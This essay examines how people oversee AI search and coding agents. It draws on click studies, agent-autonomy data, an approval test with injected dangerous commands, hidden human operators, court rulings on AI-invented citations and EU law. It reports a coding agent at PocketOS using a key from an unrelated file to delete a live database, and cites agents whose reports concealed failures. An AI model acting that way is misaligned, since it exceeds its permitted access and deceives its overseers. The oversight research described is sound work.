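|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
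| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Most of these summaries (88%) cited at least three sources, so people rarely lacked a link to follow.

According to PPC Land, Google called this "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" and said it had seen no significant drop in total traffic to websites. Total traffic is a different measure, since it can hold steady when each search produces fewer clicks but people search more.

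The complaint about the mix of searches is stronger. Only 8% of searches with one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53% of those with ten words or more. Someone who types the name of a shop wants to visit its site and will click through to it regardless of what else is on the page. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may never have clicked anything. So searches with summaries might have led to fewer clicks even without the summaries. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so some people probably saw a different page from the one it recorded. Such errors tend to make a real difference look smaller.

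An experiment avoids both problems. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks early this year. For a random 374 of them, the extension removed Google's AI overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure. These are the results for searches that triggered an overview:

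| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

The overviews therefore cut clicks by about 38%. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved alike. The experiment also allows a rough test of Google's objection. In the group that saw Google as usual, people made 0.38 clicks per search with an overview and 0.63 without, a gap of 40%. Pew made the same kind of comparison, and here it gives almost the same result as the experiment. The mix of searches therefore probably explains little of Pew's gap, although Pew recorded far fewer clicks overall.

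The effect came entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of overviews appeared. In a later summary with slightly updated figures, Agarwal and Sen add that links inside the overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. The experiment found no difference in how long people stayed or how quickly they left between those who clicked through from pages with and without an overview, although Google had claimed that overviews led to more engaged visits.

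People made many of the extra clicks in searches without an overview because they still needed an answer, not to check one. They may have believed the first page they opened, but they at least had a source in front of them. In the laboratory experiment by Bink and colleagues, 64% of those who saw a wrong overview opened at least one result, whereas in Agarwal and Sen's data only 28% of searches with an overview led to a click. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts people answering a set question and the second counts single searches. Still, the gap is consistent with people checking less when nobody has set them a task.

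People whose overviews had disappeared rated their searches as just as easy, and the results as just as good, as people who still had them did. Users therefore reported no benefit from the overviews, but those who had them opened fewer pages without being less satisfied. The survey couldn't show whether anyone ended up with a wrong answer.

The experiment covers only desktop Chrome users who had signed up for paid studies, and the paper is a preliminary draft. The experiment also sent a third group to AI Mode for every search. Those who stayed clicked even less, but many left, and some installed other extensions to get the ordinary results back.

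### How programmers supervise a coding agent

Clicks show whether people look at sources after getting an answer. The most detailed public records of people supervising an agent while it works come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, an agent that reads and edits program files and runs commands. When Anthropic collected these records, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they had told it not to, and they could interrupt it at any time.

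Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

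The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes of an agent working alone in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, as many new users arrived.

Claude also stopped itself to ask for clarification, and did so more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, though Anthropic gives the rates only in a chart. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped because a request was vague or incomplete (13%) or to get approval before acting (11%). The increase on complex tasks is encouraging, because an agent that knows when to ask should ask more on harder tasks. But the data don't show whether Claude asked about the tasks it would otherwise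 have got wrong, and Anthropic concedes that some questions may have been unnecessary. By comparison, the web research agents in Sharma and Suchdev's test never asked for clarification.

Anthropic also sells its models to companies that build their own agents. Claude reviewed nearly a million actions by such agents and estimated that a person was involved in 73% of them. This is an upper limit because Claude sometimes reported a person where there was none. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. Only 0.8% of the actions, about 8,000, looked irreversible, and some of those may have been tests.

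Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

This division suits programming better than research, because tests catch many bad choices in code. When an agent researches a visa, choosing between a travel guide and the consulate's page is an execution decision, yet it determines the answer.

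People who knew the subject also got more work out of each request. A novice's prompt led to about 5 actions, and an expert's to about 12. Success could be confirmed from the record, for example by a passed test, in 15% of novices' sessions and 28–33% of sessions by people of intermediate skill or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

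Part of this pattern comes from the method. Claude rated each person's expertise from signs in the session, such as what the person asked it to verify and which of them corrected the other. A session in which the user was confused will tend to get a low expertise rating and also to end badly. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds and values of work, but confusion can still affect both the rating and the outcome. If the result holds anyway, any loss of skill among supervisors is more serious.

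### Watching better or checking less

Anthropic thinks experienced users both approve more actions automatically and interrupt more often because they have changed how they supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, they move from in the loop to on the loop. The Decoder is more skeptical in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, pointing out that experienced users grant agents much more freedom without intervening much more often.

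The sceptical reading has some support, because experienced users may set off longer chains of actions, which would leave more in each turn to interrupt. Suppose their turns grew from 5 actions to 12, the gap between novices and experts in the later study. Interruptions would then fall from 1 per 100 actions to about 0.75, even though the rate per turn rose from 5% to 9%. This is only an illustration, because the two studies group people differently, one by number of sessions and the other by knowledge of the subject. But it shows that the rise in interruptions per turn could go with closer or looser supervision.

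In 32% of interruptions, people gave the agent missing context or a correction. In 17% they stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions, they step in to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. They may have trusted agents more from the start, in which case the rise in automatic approval is due more to who kept using the product than to what they learned from it. Some of the rise also comes from people finally changing a setting they had never liked.

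These numbers alone aren't enough to decide between the two readings, because they don't include the mistakes that people missed. Inside Anthropic, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That suggests people needed to step in less, but Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded.

All these figures come from the agent's vendor, which benefits if supervision appears to work well. Anthropic warns that its findings may not apply in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The later study also leaves out sessions with no person taking part, which make up a substantial share of all use.

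### Approving 97 prompts in 100

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measures attention more directly. People approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with all such requests turned off. But people reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve requests without reading them. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer also approves 97%. The approval rate alone doesn't show how many harmful requests reviewers reject, which is the important measure. People's responses to plans suggest that they do push back when they have enough information to judge. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and many users have an opinion about that, whereas a request to run one command among hundreds gives them little basis for a decision.

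To measure what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one, much like the canaries that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been clicking fastest from the start, so tiredness need not explain the whole drop.

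The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. But the project wasn't theirs, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Anthropic also ran the study while preparing to replace these requests with an automatic check called auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

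The automatic check missed 116 dangerous commands, and people refused only 6 of them. A person reviewing what got past the check would therefore have caught about 5% of the remaining dangers, compared with 13.6% when working alone. Together, the check and the person would have stopped 89.6%. This fits the earlier warning that an automatic check can leave a reviewer with the harder errors. The testers judged single commands, so the results don't show that people are useless as supervisors of agents. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

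### People behind the agent

In Anthropic's records, the person supervising the agent is its user. Some services that look autonomous rely on a person the user doesn't know about.

In September 2026 Meta announced that its personal agent Muse could phone American businesses for tasks such as booking a haircut or asking whether an item was in stock. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, found internal posts describing "a human agent layer", through which Muse could pass a request to a person who made the call. One employee wrote that a tester had learned only after the call that a person had made it. According to *Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, Meta had switched the feature on for half of its employees. Some of them objected that private information could reach call-centre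 contractors. One said the transcript of his call showed the contractor making a racist reference.

A Meta vice-president admitted that the company should have disclosed the arrangement first and said it had withdrawn the feature for now. A spokesman said feedback from employees had been overwhelmingly positive and Meta would release the feature only with proper disclosures. The reports describe a test on employees, so they don't show that contractors made calls for the public. It is also unclear how many of the test calls went to people.

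Better reasoning alone couldn't solve the problem Meta was working on, because an agent can't complete a call if the other side refuses to talk to it. One employee complained that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard an AI. The vice-president wrote that in some tests human callers succeeded 95–98% of the time, more often than the AI.

Google's Duplex system phoned restaurants to book tables, and in 2019 Google said that about a quarter of the calls began with a human caller. Shivam reports in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* that a person had to step in on 15% of the calls the AI began. If both figures describe the same set of calls, a person took part in about 36% of them and the AI handled the other 64% alone.

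Google designed Duplex to recognise calls it couldn't complete and signal an operator. When Google moved it to a new kind of task, experienced operators supervised it live until it reached the required quality. This is close to Karnofsky's condition that people should see a step work before they skip reviewing it. Google also limited the system to a few narrow tasks, so operators had a limited range of calls to learn from.

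Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, added a shopping feature in November 2024. When the news site TechCrunch used it to buy toothpaste, the first order failed after three hours because the product was out of stock, and a second took eight hours. A spokeswoman said that people occasionally helped, partly to avoid buying the wrong product. The company didn't disclose how often they stepped in or whether they watched purchases as they happened. OpenAI designed its browser agent, Operator, to hand control back to the user when it got stuck, so the user does more of the work but knows which part the agent couldn't do.

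Hidden human operators make a service's results a poor guide to the AI's ability. Suppose an agent books 70% of tables by itself and operators book nearly all the rest. Customers see a success rate close to 100% and may trust the agent with a task for which no operator is available. Outside researchers could also overestimate the agent. Anthropic notes that an agent may appear to run alone in its records even though the customer's staff review the work later.

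A user can be out of the loop while a contractor is in it, so anyone claiming autonomy has to specify whose involvement they count. The most informative figure would be the share of tasks that an agent finishes without anyone, including operators, stepping in. Duplex's share in 2019 was roughly 64%. Perplexity gave no such figure, and Koebler couldn't establish one for Muse.

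## Who answers for a result nobody checked

A search engine leaves seven jobs to its user. An agent can do most of the first six, but it can't do the seventh, which is to answer for the conclusion, because it has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose. When an unchecked result does harm, somebody has to decide which person or company answers for it. Courts have had the most practice deciding this in cases involving lawyers, who had a duty to check their sources long before the software existed.

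### Invented cases in court filings

The best-known early example is Mata v. Avianca, a New York injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six rulings that didn't exist. When the airline and the court questioned the rulings, the lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies that ChatGPT had also written. One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and believed it when it said yes. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, less for the original mistake than for failing as gatekeepers and then refusing to correct the record.

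Under Rule 11 of the US federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing already certifies that existing law supports its arguments, as far as a reasonable inquiry can show. Courts are unusually good at catching invented sources because opposing lawyers gain by looking them up. Most research reports have no such opponent, so similar mistakes may go unnoticed.

The number of cases has grown quickly. Charlotin's database held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It held 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026), a software vendor. That is fewer than two new cases a day in 2025 and about five a day in 2026, with little difference in the rate before and after 17 May. The figures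 cover only cases that judges wrote about and Charlotin found, so they don't show what share of filings contain invented sources.

Checking even a few citations would have caught many of these mistakes. In Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a New York trademark case, a lawyer cited 60 cases in one brief, and 14 of them didn't exist. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), he put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Looking up ten of the 60 at random would have taken half an hour, at three minutes each, and given him about a 95% chance of finding at least one invented case.

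The lawyer cited more invented cases in his filings after the court had challenged him. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She objected to his refusal to verify what the AI produced, not to the use of AI in legal research.

Other courts have been more lenient. In Mercante v. Tarzia, also decided in October 2026, a Brooklyn judge found that a lawyer had broken Rule 11 by citing an invented case but imposed no sanction. According to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026), sanctions under the rule are optional and may go no further than deterrence requires. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 284 Canadian decisions on misuse of AI by early November. Of these, 42% ended in a warning, 35% had no recorded sanction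 and 23% brought a severe one. One reason may be that 83% of the decisions examined involved people without a lawyer, who have no professional licence at stake and less practice in finding and reading judgments. In June, however, a tribunal ordered an Ontario lawyer to pay $31,150 in costs, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). An expert called it the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

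### Ayinde and the people behind the signature

England's leading ruling, the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), covers two cases. In the first, a junior barrister cited five invented cases in a housing claim. The judge who first dealt with it could not determine whether AI had produced them, according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025). He still ordered her legal team to pay the costs they had wasted and referred them to their regulators. In the second, a solicitor relied on 18 non-existent cases that his client had found with AI tools and online searches.

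The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them in their work. This is verification in the strict sense because the evidence comes from outside the tool. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it covers those who rely on a trainee's work or an internet search.

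The court also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to make sure their colleagues understood their duties, and warned that courts would ask in future whether they had. It said that public criticism alone would rarely be enough. But it brought no contempt proceedings against either lawyer, according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025). In the barrister's case, this was partly because others might have failed to train and supervise her.

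The problem has continued. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 suspected or confirmed cases in the UK. *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a search of published judgments that found at least 25 affected cases this year in England and Wales. In one of them, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a mother's interviews and asked it for a victim statement that would make a judge weep. The court left the attacker's four-year sentence in place, and the officer lost their frontline role.

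In another recent case, a senior crown prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory. According to the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search. If so, she used AI for part of her research, whether or not she noticed. Other people searching for web pages may also copy the AI answer shown above the results.

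Some of the people who answer for such mistakes had little chance to catch them. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief containing AI fabrications but fined only two of them, either $3,000 each or $3,000 in total. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. In a New York case, by contrast, a lawyer gave up his chance to check by letting others file papers under his login that he had not written or reviewed. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* reports that the court held he could not delegate his duties under Rule 11.

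Judges can make the same mistake, and then the remedy has to come from a higher court. A federal judge in Mississippi issued an order with an invented citation, made-up extracts from a law and statements by people who didn't exist. He said a law clerk had used an AI tool and called the errors clerical, but he had signed the order. In October 2026 an appeals court gave the case to another judge because an observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

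### Companies that answer through a machine

A lawyer chooses to use a tool and can check the result. When a company offers a tool to the public, the dispute is usually about whether the company or the person who believed the tool should bear the loss.

Moffatt v. Air Canada, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024, is the standard example. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral. The airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. But the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and it refused to refund the difference. The chatbot's message linked to a page with the correct policy.

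Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and found negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its information accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link, but the tribunal replied that he had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. He received about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal learned little about how the chatbot worked, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the technology.

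Google made a similar argument in Munich about a search tool. Its AI overviews had linked two publishers to fraud. The judgment, LG München I (2026), lists claims that one publisher lured customers into subscriptions, demanded money they had already paid and changed its name to avoid detection. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Landgericht*, the software had mixed in information about other, dubious companies and made connections that did not appear in any of the pages it linked to.

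The publishers first complained to Google by email. According to the English version of the judgment in PPC Land (2026), Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to a form. They filled in the form, and Google asked for more information. On 28 May 2026 the court issued an interim injunction that forbids Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

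German courts had treated search engines as guides to other people's pages, liable only after someone reported an obvious violation. The Munich court gave three reasons for treating Google's AI Overview differently, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The overview used its own words, and it made claims found in none of its sources. The third reason was that the people it harmed would otherwise have no legal remedy. They could pursue the writer of a page in an ordinary search result, but nobody else had written these claims.

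Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that having to check every answer would make the summaries pointless, according to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*. The objection is strong against a company that promotes the feature as a way to save time. It also fits Pew's browsing records, in which people hardly ever opened a summary's sources.

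The Munich ruling is interim, and Google could still appeal when the court issued it. Xpert.Digital quotes a company statement that it planned to appeal. Days later, a Berlin court ruled on a related question, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), Vetrugno considers the falsehood in the Munich case ordinary but the theory of liability new.

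The courts have yet to give a comparable answer in the main American case. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, claims that Google's AI overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, from PPC Land, reports that customers cancelled contracts after reading similar claims in a Google search. The pages the overview cited did mention lawsuits against solar companies, but Wolf River was not a defendant in them, according to *Lawsuit Tests Defamation Law's Application to AI Hallucinations* in Today's General Counsel. As a private company, Wolf River has to prove only that Google was negligent, whereas a public figure would have to prove that Google knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

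In a letter to Google, the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). So far the reported rulings concern only which court will hear the case. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to state court because Google had moved it to federal court too late (Mealey's, *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says*, 2026). In Illinois, a man sued Google over an AI overview that described him as serving a life sentence for murder. Google's motion to dismiss that case was pending in November 2025 (Mealey's, *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues*, 2025).

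### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte charged Australia's employment department about A$440,000 for a report on the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in July, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that it contained references to academic works that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. He became suspicious when he saw that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, whose title was outside her field.

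Deloitte corrected the report in October, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI language model and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

No court had to decide who was responsible, because Deloitte had sold the report under its own name. Its staff could have looked up the references before delivering the report, and the department could have done so before publishing it. But the person who caught the mistake had no duty to check anything and happened to know the field. Without him, the references might still be there. The penalty can also be small, as Deloitte kept most of its fee after the refund.

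### A deletion that took nine seconds

The mistakes so far were all in text that someone had time to check before acting. That wasn't true at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. Crane described what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* and in an interview in Aquino's *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (2026).

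1. The agent found that its login details didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for a key that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. That key gave full access to the Railway account.
4. It sent one command. Railway's system asked for no confirmation.

The command deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds. Car rental companies lost their reservation records. Railway later helped recover data and added safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI.

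The agent wrongly inferred that the volume belonged only to the test system. This is the same sort of mistake as taking €60 for the current visa fee, except that here the agent acted on it. Crane was watching but could do nothing in nine seconds. To prevent it beforehand, PocketOS could have kept such a powerful key out of the agent's reach, Railway could have required confirmation or limited what the key could do, and Cursor could have stopped the agent from using keys it found outside its task.

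Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, pointing out that he had used one of the best models on sale and had written explicit safety rules for it. He is an interested party, but the sequence of events doesn't depend on his opinion of the vendors. The case also shows that when no court is involved, the loss stays with whoever suffers it. PocketOS had to restore the data, and its customers had to get by without their bookings in the meantime.

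### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

These cases turned on old rules about professional conduct, negligence and reputation. The European Union has also written rules specifically about human control of AI, and Article 14 of its AI Act is the most detailed. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The person in charge of oversight must be able to:

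- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button.

For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

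These duties don't apply yet, so as of December 2026 a company can't be in breach of Article 14. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

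Most search tools will stay outside it even then, because the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, not by how autonomous it is or how often it makes mistakes. The sensitive areas include education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. An agent that tells a traveller the wrong visa fee is not high-risk, but a system that helps a government examine visa applications generally is. A tool that helps a judge research the law is also high-risk, while the same tool in a lawyer's office is not. The Act would therefore cover a research tool used for the Mississippi judge's order as high-risk, but not one used for the brief in Mata v. Avianca.

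A system in a sensitive area can also be exempt from the duties if it only performs a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision, unless it profiles people. A search agent that gathers background for a benefits officer without profiling anyone might qualify, although the officer's decision could depend entirely on a page the agent didn't open.

### Automated decisions and defective software

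Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, permitted by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person affected can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

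The right under Article 22 belongs to the person the decision is about, who is often not the user. A traveller who asks for a trip plan gets no protection, because nobody has decided anything about her. But if an employer has a research agent look into job applicants, and software rejects those with a poor report, the applicants are protected even though they never used the agent.

An employer might try to avoid the rule by having somebody click "reject". To prevent this, guidelines from European data protection authorities require meaningful review by a person with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By that reasoning, an agent's report could count as the decision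 if the manager who receives it nearly always follows it. The court hasn't ruled on such a report, though, and a score is easier to follow mechanically than ten pages of text.

The third law, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, covers compensation. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

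But the directive would help few of the people in these cases. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for work, but not purely financial loss, such as Moffatt's fare or a €25 shortfall at the visa counter. PocketOS couldn't use it because its database was for professional use. The directive also doesn't treat information itself as a product, so it is unclear how far it would apply to a search agent that is working normally and repeats a false claim. It would most clearly cover a patient injured by a software fault in a health app.

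EU law leaves most wrong answers to national rules on contracts, negligence and defamation. The Commission proposed a separate directive on fault and AI but withdrew it in 2025.

### Does naming a responsible person help?

All these rules make a person or a company answer for the result. People disagree about whether this improves results or only settles whom to blame.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and finds two faults. People mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and correcting only those. The promise of a human check also makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, while letting vendors and agencies blame the overseer when those systems fail. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that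 absorbs the impact of a crash. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the work of overseeing AI agents falls almost entirely on users, who have almost no means of doing it.

The defence starts from incentives. In Aquino's article, Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, argues that only a human can be accountable for what AI produces. Without that principle, each party can blame the machine, as Air Canada tried to. Some experimental evidence also supports the defence. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. But in an earlier study of professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues, telling them that they were accountable made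 no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more.

The court cases are weak evidence of whether fines deter people from filing unchecked AI output. Judges have publicly fined lawyers since 2023, and the database still grows by about five cases a day. But many more people use AI now, and anyone who checks their work because of Mata v. Avianca never appears in the database. Many of those who do appear represent themselves and may never have heard of the case.

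Both sides have a point, and the cases suggest that the answer depends on whether the responsible person could realistically have caught the error. The lawyer in Flycatcher could have caught it with half an hour and a legal database, so holding him responsible gives other lawyers a good reason to check. His client had neither the brief's sources nor the training to check them, and still lost the case. The Delaware lawyer had the training but little time. Crane could see what was happening but had no time to stop the command. Holding him responsible for not stopping it would achieve nothing, though holding him responsible for where he kept his keys might help.

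Green's remedy keeps people involved. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its overseers can do their job before the public gets a say on whether to adopt it. An employer could gather that evidence by planting errors for reviewers to find. If reviewers miss most of them, as Anthropic's testers did, their approval is a poor basis for blaming them.

Ayinde takes a similar approach by making heads of chambers answer for training, and the Munich ruling makes Google answer for what it publishes. Both put responsibility on someone who can change how the work is done. But when everyone shares a duty to check, nobody may do it. Aquino gives the example of an agent that explains a company's parental leave policy, works out what an employee is entitled to, suggests a plan and files the request. If the advice is wrong, the human resources, IT and compliance departments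 could each assume that another was checking it. James Cook of IBM recommends deciding beforehand which of them owns the result.

Aquino reports that a study by Boston Consulting Group and a Boston University professor found that managers reviewed documents less carefully when they believed an "AI employee" had written them. A company that describes software as a colleague may therefore weaken the human review that its own defence depends on.

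### What an agent has to record

Deciding who could have caught a mistake requires knowing what happened, and in several of these cases nobody could be sure. In the first Ayinde ruling, the judge couldn't tell whether AI had been involved. In the New York case about the borrowed login, the clue was a sentence left in the brief that an AI tool had written to introduce its improved version of the text. Moffatt won partly because he had a screenshot of the chatbot's message. The Munich publishers also relied on an image of the overview. By the time Google was handling their complaint, similar searches were producing other summaries, some with a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

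An agent's log would replace this guesswork if it contained:

- **Instructions.** The user's request, the developer's standing instructions and any later changes. At PocketOS, these would show whether the safety rules actually reached the model.
- **Versions.** The model, the harness, the tools and their settings. A company may replace a model within months, and a new one may not repeat the mistake.
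- **Steps.** Every search, page request and action in order, including those that failed, with the account or key the agent used.
- **Sources.** The address of each page, the time, and a copy of the text the agent received. The live page may change the next day, and an agent may receive different text from a person.
- **Approvals.** Who approved what, when, and what the screen showed them at that moment.

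In the visa fee example, such a log would distinguish cases that look the same in the finished report. If the consulate's site blocked the agent and the report didn't mention it, the fault lies mostly with the design. If the agent warned the traveller and she approved the payment anyway, the fault is hers. It is also hers if she told the agent to use only her favourite guide, though a good agent would have objected. If the consulate's page still listed €60, neither she nor the agent's developer did much wrong.

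The log has to come from the software around the model, not from the model's own account. After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it and published the answer as a written confession. But a model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the text in front of it, and it may not describe what led to the action. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasoning that didn't reflect what had driven their actions, and wrote reports that concealed failures. Developers may also hide the chain of thought, as OpenAI does, so an outside investigator might have only the actions to go on. In this case, the actions are enough to establish that the agent took a key from an unrelated file.

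The AI Act will require logs, but again only for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must automatically record events over their lifetime that help identify risks and monitor how they work. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. For remote biometric identification, the logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the names of the people who verified it. The Act requires nothing as specific for search agents. But the new liability rules give manufacturers a reason to keep records, since a company that can't produce evidence a court has ordered may have to prove that its product wasn't defective.

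Keeping a full log creates privacy risks. A traveller's log could contain her passport and bank details and every page the agent read for her, and the GDPR forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A company could keep the list of steps for longer than the contents, or encrypt the contents so that only she can release them in a dispute. The log's size is less of a problem after a failure. Nobody could read a full log before accepting a report, but an investigator who already knows the fee was wrong can search it for "€85".
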